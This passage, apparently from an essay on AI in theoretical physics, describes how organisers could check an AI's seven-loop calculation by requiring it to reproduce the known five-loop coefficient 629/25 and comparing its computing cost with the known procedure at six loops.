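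The organisers could first repeat the five-loop calculation with current software and then try six loops, where 16 powers correspond to 4⅓ dimensions. They could then extrapolate from the measured cost. The AI's own program would have to reproduce the 629/25 at five loops before anyone trusted its result at seven. If the known procedure used up the budget at six loops and the AI finished seven on the same budget, specialists would have good reason to search the logs for a new method, perhaps one based on the relations that Bern and colleagues noticed.
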